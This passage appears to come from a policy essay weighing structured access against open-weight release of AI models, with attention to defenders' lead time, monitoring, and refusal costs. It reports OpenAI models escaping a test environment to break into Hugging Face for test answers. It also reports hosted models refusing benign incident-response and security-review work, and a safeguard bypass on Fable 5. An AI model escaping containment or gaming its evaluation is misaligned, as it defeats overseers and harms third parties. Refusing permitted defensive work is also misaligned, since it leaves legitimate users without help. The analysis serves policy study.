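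Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the proposal of Seger and colleagues, a developer withholds a model if an assessment finds a serious threat. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish an advanced model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks. The rules lead to different decisions when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which is often the case. Özcan and colleagues fear that society may discover it has passed a dangerous threshold only after people misuse a released model. Their rule guards against this. But a developer can rarely prove that no one will find a harmful use for a general-purpose model, so a strict version of the rule would keep many harmless models private.

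Toh and Jain (2026) propose a more detailed scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which sorts AI systems into three tiers. The lowest tier is for learning and contains open-weight models with deliberately limited abilities. In the middle tier, for research and development, weaker models may be open, while users of stronger ones may have to register and accept monitoring. The top tier covers systems "at or near the frontier". Only vetted organisations could use these systems, and they could not download them.

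To assign a tier, an evaluator would look at a system's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The system would get the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a developer could not avoid the top tier by calling a powerful model educational. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators to assign the tiers, which partly addresses the old complaint that OpenAI alone decided who could use GPT-3.

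Toh and Jain also explain why the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of danger, though regulators like it because developers can calculate it in advance. As methods improve, developers get more ability from the same computing. Further training of an existing base model can also add dangerous skills, as it did with GLM-5.3. They would rely mainly on direct tests of dangerous abilities to separate the middle tier from the top one. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* also criticizes fixed computing limits, calling them arbitrary and objecting that open models have already passed those in the European Union, which leaves the models' developers with uncertain legal liability.

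That choice fits awkwardly with their description of the top tier. Kimi K3, which came out two months before their paper, scored just below the best American models on sale and seems to belong there. If the tiers depend on nearness to the frontier, Kimi K3 will drop to the middle tier once better models appear, even though it will be just as dangerous. If they depend on the tests, it will stay in the top tier permanently. Seger and colleagues had avoided this confusion by refusing to define their threshold relative to the frontier. But their approach has trouble with models that people can already download, as they can Kimi K3.

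### When a rival publishes first

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that could seriously help an unskilled person attack a power grid. A rival then publishes such a model. The developer has a similar one and must decide whether its promise still makes sense.

The marginal-risk test suggests that releasing a model adds little risk when attackers can already download a rival's model of the same strength. Seger and colleagues include "counterfactual possession", meaning how likely an attacker is to get the same knowledge some other way, among the factors that decide whether publication favours attackers. Anderljung and Hazell's formula also weakens the case for restriction, because misusers can escape it by switching to the rival's model, which reduces its effect on misuse. Legitimate users can switch too, so the restriction also hinders them less. But misusers have a stronger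 reason to leave a service that monitors them, so the restriction probably becomes less targeted.

If every developer reasons like this, the threshold rises. For example, suppose the original threshold is 50 on a scale of dangerous ability, and a developer may publish anything up to 5 points above the strongest model already available. Starting from a published model at 50, ten releases could take the level to 100 without anyone breaking the rule. The small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about add up in this way. The marginal-risk test correctly measures what each release adds, but it doesn't measure the total increase.

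One remedy is to keep the point of comparison fixed. In the RAND experiment, the control group had the internet but no AI model. Repeating the experiment today with the same kind of control group would measure all the help that AI now provides. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting its power grid needs that measurement, as does anyone who wants to know whether the original threshold has been passed. If the control group instead had last year's best open model, the experiment would measure only what the newest one adds, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish.

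A fixed comparison shows that the danger has grown, but it gives the developer in the example little reason to keep its promise, because withholding the model would give up the benefits of openness and prevent little harm. Özcan and colleagues describe the same difficulty, noting that one company can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

Developers still have some reasons to hold back. Two models with the same test scores are seldom equally useful to an attacker, since one may be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. Seger's point about hosting sites also applies, because removing one dangerous model from the main sites is at least conceivable, but becomes less so with each further developer that publishes an equivalent. This argument weakens quickly as copies spread, though.

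Seger and colleagues would lift the restriction on a model when society's defences have improved, and a rival's release does not improve them. This suggests that it is better to keep the danger threshold where it was and change the response when a model passes it. Passing the threshold is a reason to withhold the weights while no such model is public, and mainly a reason to strengthen defences once one is. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, takes this approach when it asks Europe to build up its resilience against powerful models that it does not control.

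The answer may also differ from one danger to another. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. If Anthropic is right, withholding a model with similar hacking skills now protects very little, though withholding a much more capable one may still protect a great deal. GLM-5.3's release does not weaken the case for withholding a model that could help make a biological weapon, unless GLM-5.3 can give the same help. Developers therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of harm, rather than a single one for all "dangerous" models.

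## The second revision: controlled access buys time for defenders

The lead-time argument assumes that a rival will publish a model as dangerous as the one being withheld, which would weaken the threshold argument. Keeping a dangerous capability behind an API can't stop it from spreading, but it can delay when anyone can download it, giving defenders time to prepare. OpenAI had said something similar about GPT-2 in 2019. Between 2023 and 2025, several writers explained in more detail why capabilities spread and how people should use the extra time.

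### Why large developers get there first

Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) trace falls like this to two causes. The computation that AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for the photograph task about every nine months. Either improvement gives a developer more performance for the same budget.

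Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this growing efficiency, adapted from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so developers who already had the best models can train better ones.

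In a hypothetical case, a large company trying to build the best model in the world, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual cannot yet train a model that finds serious flaws in software. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then the large company's models can do much more. Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will appear first at the largest developers and spread from there.

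A large company keeps its advantage only while better performance is still useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while everyone else caught up. If hacking had a similar limit, defenders could not count on having a better model than their attackers, although a large company could still run many more copies of its model.

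Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people a "critical period". Governments could use this time to learn from developers what to expect, to control other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment, and to commission defensive tools built on leading developers' stronger models. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only AI models they have trained themselves. They then drop that assumption and warn that publishing weights spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. The critical period can therefore end as soon as one developer publishes a model with the dangerous capability, perhaps years before an individual could afford to train one.

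### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates measures that change what models can do or who can use them, such as structured access, from adaptation, which reduces the harm a capability does once it has spread. The same distinction exists in climate policy, between cutting emissions and adjusting to a warmer world. The paper's co-authors include Anderljung, who had written about when to restrict capabilities, and Heim.

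They expect restrictions to become less practical with time. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps one day individual citizens.

Adaptation can reduce harm at three points. Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a power grid. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute such groups. *Defence* makes the attempt more likely to fail, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws in the grid's software. *Remedy* limits the damage if the attack succeeds, for example with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

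Structured access helps by giving people more time to adapt. The adaptations themselves would be worth making even if every developer published every model. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages, and that defenders use those systems before widely available ones catch up. They also worry that institutions move slowly, noting that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking.

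Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering people who think that only lasting nonproliferation can prevent catastrophic misuse. Their strategy is to track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build safeguards into AI systems. Toner agrees with them about the danger but thinks their strategy would fail and would damage freedom if governments seriously pursued it.

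Toner's reason is that a policy can aim either at the frontier or at a fixed capability. Frontier models stay expensive, so a government can track the few companies that train them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, gets cheaper every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon required less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An AI ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly to enforce even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

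Toner does support a limited delay, in which companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Structured access then has to achieve much less than it did in Shevlane's theory, because the developer only has to delay attackers.

A buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it becomes widely available. Better forecasting and slower release can therefore both lengthen it. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI's tests suggested its models were close to doing so.

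Toner proposes that during a buffer, governments teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, and encourage security companies to build the best models' abilities into widely used software before attackers have them. Against biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch and claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

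Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats might arrive together, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3's unexpected jump in hacking ability in 2026 came close to the second case.

### A lead over misusers and a lead over a rival country

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 prompted a different argument about lead time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the release did not weaken the case for American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million two years later. He estimated that DeepSeek's base model came close to American models seven to ten months older,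 and that its low cost was roughly in line with that trend.

Companies spend such savings on training better models, so the frontier stays expensive. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027. Export controls could keep China from getting that many chips, which would leave the United States and its allies ahead. Their lead might last, because AI could help them build still better AI.

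Toner and Amodei both start from falling costs, but they want a lead over different adversaries. Amodei says he wants to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. The lead-time argument for structured access is about criminals and terrorists, who may live anywhere and don't need the best model.

Suppose American companies always stay seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies publish their weights, each new capability still reaches criminals seven months after American companies develop it. The better American models protect people from those criminals only if someone has already used them to fix the systems the criminals would attack.

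Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that frontier models need. The controls might indirectly lengthen defenders' lead over misusers by slowing the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. But Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

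People who argue for restricting access often don't separate these aims. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation talk publicly about hackers and bioterrorists, but when pressed say they want to delay open releases by a year or two, give defenders time to adapt and prevent China from stealing American models. Many also worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control. These may all be good aims, but success at one is poor evidence of success at another. For example, American models could lead on a benchmark while hospitals still hadn't patched their computers.

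### Giving defenders the capability first

A delay helps defenders most if they can use the new capability while attackers can't. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. It criticises developers for deciding whom to serve mainly by considering misuse, without checking whether important defenders can get and use the capability. Attackers may get a similar capability from an open model just behind the frontier, steal a better model or build their own. If defenders have nothing comparable, they face what the report calls an "offensive overhang".

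The report describes three approaches, which get stricter as a model becomes more dangerous:

- *Promote Access* suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer may publish the model, and may also offer early access or financial incentives to defenders who would otherwise not adopt it.
- *Manage Access* suits capabilities of medium risk. The developer checks users' identities, monitors them and decides which functions each group can use.
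- *Deny by Default* suits the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give an attacker the abilities of a nation state. Only a few carefully vetted defenders can use them.

Even the strictest approach should help people who never use the model. In one of the report's schemes, a government or other operator keeps a very capable system to itself and runs simulated attacks on other organisations to show them their weaknesses. In another, a developer gives a small group of trusted defenders early access so that they can find flaws in important software and detect threats better. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model to secure their software.

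It is difficult to choose which defenders should get access. Under the report's proposal, more powerful models would generally go only to organisations mature enough to use them safely, but hospitals and schools, which suffer daily ransomware attacks, often lack the staff and money to qualify. The report therefore suggests giving priority to software suppliers and security companies, whose work protects many others. This is sensible, but a small hospital then has to wait for its supplier to fix the software and for someone to install the fix.

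### What a few months are worth

A simple formula shows how much depends on the speed of that work. Suppose that every system still exposed has the same chance of being made safe in any given month. If *L* is the lead in months and *T* is the average time needed to protect a system, then:

*Share of systems defended = 1 − exp(−L/T)*

These figures are illustrative, and *T* is assumed, not measured. If *T* is 6 months, a lead of 4 months protects about 49 per cent of systems, a lead of 7 months 69 per cent, and a lead of 12 months 86 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which would protect only about 7 per cent of systems on the same assumptions.

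The second column of percentages assumes that defenders get the model three months late. The third assumes that they get it immediately and that fixes take six months on average to write and publish, but system owners then take another six months on average to install them.

| Lead | Defenders start at once | Defenders start 3 months late | Installation takes another 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 49% | 15% | 14% |
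| 7 months | 69% | 49% | 33% |
| 12 months | 86% | 78% | 59% |

A late start does the most damage when the lead is short. With a 4-month lead, it leaves about a third of all systems unprotected that would otherwise have been safe, compared with less than a tenth with a 12-month lead. Slow installation reduces protection in every row, and protection would fall further if some owners never installed the fixes. If 40 per cent never did, no lead would protect more than 60 per cent of systems.

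Slow repair is a realistic worry. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that AI has made it easy to produce reports of possible flaws, but that people still have to check the reports, decide which matter, and write, review and ship the fixes. The problem is especially serious for open-source software, because AI can quickly multiply the reports while the maintainers' time and funding stay the same. Many reports are also of low quality, and rejecting them takes time too. Giving more defenders better tools for finding flaws could therefore make *T* longer, unless someone also pays for the repairs.

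An article in Lawfare argues that managed access "can buy valuable time", but notes that installing fixes is hard because system administrators have to keep services running for their users while they do it. It also argues that frontier AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the writing of patches.

The formula leaves out differences between systems. Protecting 86 per cent of them may achieve little if the remaining 14 per cent include the water supply, or if an attacker can enter a network through one neglected machine. A developer with only a few months might do more good by helping the most important defenders first than by raising the overall percentage.

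### When a delay holds back the wrong people

The simple formula also assumes that no attacker gets the capability before the lead ends. Commey relaxes this assumption because a government or well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Small defenders usually have none of these options, so a restriction could delay them longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

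Commey calculates the chance that a defender is ready before both the attacker's discovery of another route and the public release:

*Chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute and *τ* is the length of the defenders' head start. If attackers never find a substitute, *λ* is zero and the result is the same as in the simpler formula. If protecting a system still takes 6 months on average and attackers need a year on average to find a substitute, the chance of success falls from 49 to 42 per cent for a 4-month head start, from 69 to 55 per cent for 7 months and from 86 to 63 per cent for 12 months. It stays below 67 per cent however long the head start is.

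In a harsher example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one is hardly more likely to.

Joshua Saxe thought that events in 2026 had produced this kind of reversal. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he complained that restrictions were keeping Mythos, Anthropic's best model, from defenders just as attackers gained a capable model, GLM-5.2, that they could run in private. He wanted policy to focus on getting AI to defenders quickly, even if some attackers also reached the closed models.

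Differential access partly answers this objection, because it lifts the restriction for the defenders it reaches. Commey also gives a reason to delay publication, which is that casual criminals rarely have another way to get a new capability and so gain almost all of it from publication, while a foreign intelligence service that already has a substitute gains little. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on which of these groups would do more damage and on how many defenders are left waiting.

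Commey's own calculations are inconclusive. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing the weights with safeguards gave the best result in 44 per cent, a head start for defenders followed by publication in 31 per cent, lasting controlled access in 18 per cent, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly real attackers find substitutes or real defenders deploy protection.

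### Delay without a plan, and harms without a quick defence

Another objection is that a delay achieves nothing if nobody uses it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from improving the infrastructure those actors would attack. Officials who restrict access could then believe they had dealt with the problem while the same systems remained exposed.

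Spending on preparation partly supports this worry. Bengio and colleagues mention a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, but technical work on resilience is only one of several causes it covers. The other recent commitments they list are worth tens of millions of dollars or less, including up to £4 million in grants from the UK's AI Security Institute. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence about which protective measures work against AI-related harms.

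Supporters of a delay can reply that it has some value even without a plan. If a public model would increase fraud each month, publishing it seven months later prevents seven months of extra fraud. This reply is weaker for a rare catastrophe, which a delay may only postpone, and the public also waits longer for the model's benefits. Even so, Toner agrees that a buffer is of little use without large, urgent projects to fill it. Commey would tie the length of a head start to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and protected assets, instead of a fixed date. That would make it harder for a developer to claim to be buying time that nobody was using, though a strict version could keep a model private indefinitely if defenders failed to act.

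Biological weapons are a harder problem because a defence may take years to build. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If protection takes 5 years on average, the simple formula gives about 11 per cent for a 7-month lead and 18 per cent for 12 months. A lead long enough for defenders to patch most of their software would therefore barely reduce their exposure to a new pathogen.

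Toner replies that defenders should begin earlier and not depend on a cure. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose, and protective equipment works against many diseases. These measures could shorten *T*, and some could begin before any model has the dangerous ability.

Pilz and colleagues think this may not be enough for capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and they want governments to prepare ways to limit the spread of such capabilities. For biological weapons, the lead-time argument therefore becomes the threshold argument again. A developer would withhold the weights until adequate defences exist, which could take many years, and the restriction would protect people only as long as every other capable developer did the same.

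## The third revision: hosted models can still be monitored, changed and withdrawn

The threshold and lead-time arguments both weaken when a rival publishes a model as dangerous as the one a developer is withholding. Advocates of structured access argue that even then, a hosted model is safer than an almost equally capable open-weight model, because the developer of a hosted model can see misuse and respond to it.

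This claim is about one service. Overall misuse may be just as high, since people the host turns away can go elsewhere.

### What a host can do after release

Publishing the weights ends a developer's power to monitor, change or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that it also makes the developer's safety tests less informative, because people may be running altered versions of the model that nobody has tested.

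Hosts usually run a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers, and stops exchanges that look harmful. Rate limits slow down anyone who gets past the classifier. Logs let investigators reconstruct what an account did before it came under suspicion. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

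Three days later, Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

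Fable 5 may not have needed withdrawing. When Anthropic tested less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, several found the same vulnerabilities. Customers therefore lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over an ability that was already widespread. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, advised businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Shevlane had described withdrawal as a power of the developer, but here a government forced the developer to use it.

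### Tighter control of the most dangerous capabilities

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic kept their general models widely available and concentrated their controls on a few abilities, especially hacking. In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security workers who verify their identity meet fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered honest security work. OpenAI also expected open-weight models with strong hacking skills to arrive soon, and wanted defenders to get its best models first.

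By April OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less and can help analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit access where it could not see how people used the model, for example because it had agreed to keep no data, so trusted users may have to give up some privacy to get the extra capability.

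Anthropic sorts requests as well as users. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the service passes it to a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said at the launch that more than 95 per cent of sessions had no such switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 as the weaker model for risky biology requests, because it is less capable in biology and so can give a malicious user less help.

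For cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of request:

- *Prohibited use* includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. Anthropic intends to block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use* includes developing exploits and penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic expects to block this until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users.
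- *Low-risk dual use* includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- *Benign use* includes installing patches, analysing logs and responding to attacks. Anthropic does not intend to block it, though the safety margin catches some of it by mistake.

The line between high and low risk moves as other models improve, because Anthropic aims to block only the vulnerability finding that other widely available models can't do. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards then and used it to discover Log4Shell, Anthropic would have rated the bypass as severe. Today it would give the same bypass its lowest rating, since every scanner detects the flaw. This approach applies the marginal-risk test to requests instead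 of releases. Each stronger open-weight model therefore reduces the number of vulnerabilities that Fable 5 should refuse to find, though the prohibited category stays the same.

### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times performing several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack.

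Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Monitoring didn't prevent the attack, however. The attackers avoided detection long enough to launch their campaign, enter some networks and extract data, and Anthropic noticed them only because the activity continued. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

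The account also comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that the security analyst Michal Wozniak dismissed the episode as exaggerated and called it advanced automation. But his criticism is about how new the attack was and doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of how it found and banned the attackers.

Anthropic has also published data on many smaller cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, while 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that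 period to 56 per cent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The data also can't show how many misusers Anthropic missed, or how many came back with new accounts. Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals stole a customer's API key for Claude and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Fable had been on general sale for less than three months, including the weeks of its suspension.

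### When misusers can move

All of these powers depend on misusers staying with the host. Let *s* be the share who move to an open-weight model that serves them equally well, so that the host can monitor only the remaining 1 − *s*. If the host stops a fraction *d* of the misuse on its own service, and all misusers do equal harm, then:

*Share of all misuse stopped = d × (1 − s)*

Nobody has measured what share of misuse a host stops on its service or what share of misusers move to open-weight models. Suppose the host stops half of the misuse on its service. It then stops 40 per cent of all misuse if a fifth of misusers move, but only 10 per cent if four fifths do. Its monitoring works equally well in both cases, and it might report fewer incidents in the second because fewer misusers would be using its service.

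Some misusers do far more harm than others. If the fifth who move cause 70 per cent of the harm, the host can reach only the other 30 per cent, and by stopping half of that it prevents 15 per cent of the total.

Saxe argues that monitoring had deterred attackers as well as catching them. Even attackers who kept an account and got a model's help left logs, which could later expose their techniques, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had limited attackers' use of AI agents for about nine months. GLM-5.2 then let them do similar work in private on eight high-end chips, and Saxe expects a black market to develop for hosting such models.

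If Saxe is right, counts of banned accounts understate what monitoring achieved, because they leave out people who were deterred from opening one. Those people would be among the first to adopt a private model. But Saxe offers no measurement of this deterrence, and the evidence from Anthropic is mixed. The Chinese and Russian groups had a lot to lose from exposure and used Claude anyway. Anthropic was still disrupting operations in August, about two months after GLM-5.2 appeared, so some misusers had apparently not switched to private models. A reader of Saxe's article was surprised that malicious users had not made more use of DeepSeek's V4 models, and suggested that large models are still hard to run and that renting them is risky because the hosting company may monitor its customers too.

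Misusers with hardware, skilled staff and long-running operations to protect, such as intelligence services and established ransomware gangs, are the most likely to leave hosted models. People whom a host has already banned also have a strong reason to leave. Novices are more likely to stay because a hosted model is easier to use. Criminals with stolen accounts are also more likely to stay, because they don't pay for the service or use their own names. The host could therefore watch many minor offenders while missing some of the most dangerous. If the black market that Saxe predicts develops, novices will find it easier to leave as well.

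The share also depends on the capability. A spammer can use any of dozens of downloadable models, so *s* may be close to 1. If no open-weight model can do what an attacker needs, *s* is zero. This supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's decision to concentrate on the most advanced hacking, but it also means the continuing-control argument depends partly on closed models staying ahead. Once an open-weight model matches those skills, monitoring reaches fewer of the people it is supposed to stop. The host can still fix flaws for its ordinary customers, who have no reason to avoid its monitoring.

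### What refusals cost defenders

Screening also blocks people who are doing nothing wrong. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which meant showing a model real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the hosted models it tried first blocked these requests because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, within the company's systems.

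*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so at least some of these refusals look like mistakes. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

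The intruder was a combination of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing their hacking skills with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI says that its security team discovered the unusual activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran the test without the controls it applies to customers' use.

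Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online education company Coursera, met refusals during more routine work. Ng's letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes asking Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent that Ng helped create. One model stopped early, and the other tried to hand the task to a less capable model. Ng's team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running them through OpenWorker itself. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help developers find flaws in their own code.

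OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could send a host the same code with the same request. Hugging Face and Ng also have reasons to favour open models and tools, because Hugging Face distributes them and Ng was promoting one. But their complaint is specific and believable, and Ng had heard similar ones from several security officers. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Anthropic already accepts much of this reasoning for finding vulnerabilities, but not for building ransomware.

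In the earlier example, a filter blocked 80 per cent of misuses and 2 per cent of good uses, and the product of the two ratios in Anderljung and Hazell's formula was 4. If four fifths of misusers move to another model, the filter stops only 16 per cent of all misuse. The product then falls to 0.8, which means the filter does more harm than good. It breaks even when three quarters of misusers have moved. Defenders can also move, which reduces what they lose, but only if they have the staff and hardware to run a large model.

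### Vetted access and its limits

Advocates of structured access reply that defenders should prove who they are and then work with fewer restrictions. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. In the example above, if vetting cut the share of good uses that the filter blocked from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the product would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. The filter would then be worth keeping even though four fifths of misusers had left.

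Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar scheme with three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, and Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, and can later narrow or withdraw the access it grants.

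The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than seven business days, so a defender needs to apply to the programme before an attack begins. The programme also normally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data, whereas Hugging Face was glad to keep sensitive data on its own systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

Accounts with fewer restrictions are also more attractive to thieves. Anthropic has told customers with Defense Access to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days. With that seven-day limit, the criminals who used a stolen key for about three weeks could have used it for one week at most.

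Developers can also give defenders a model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a company's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't instruct the model directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, which could help hospitals and utilities that already use them. Providing only results works well for predictable tasks such as scanning code, but it would have been less useful to Hugging Face's investigators, who needed to question a model about an unfamiliar attack.

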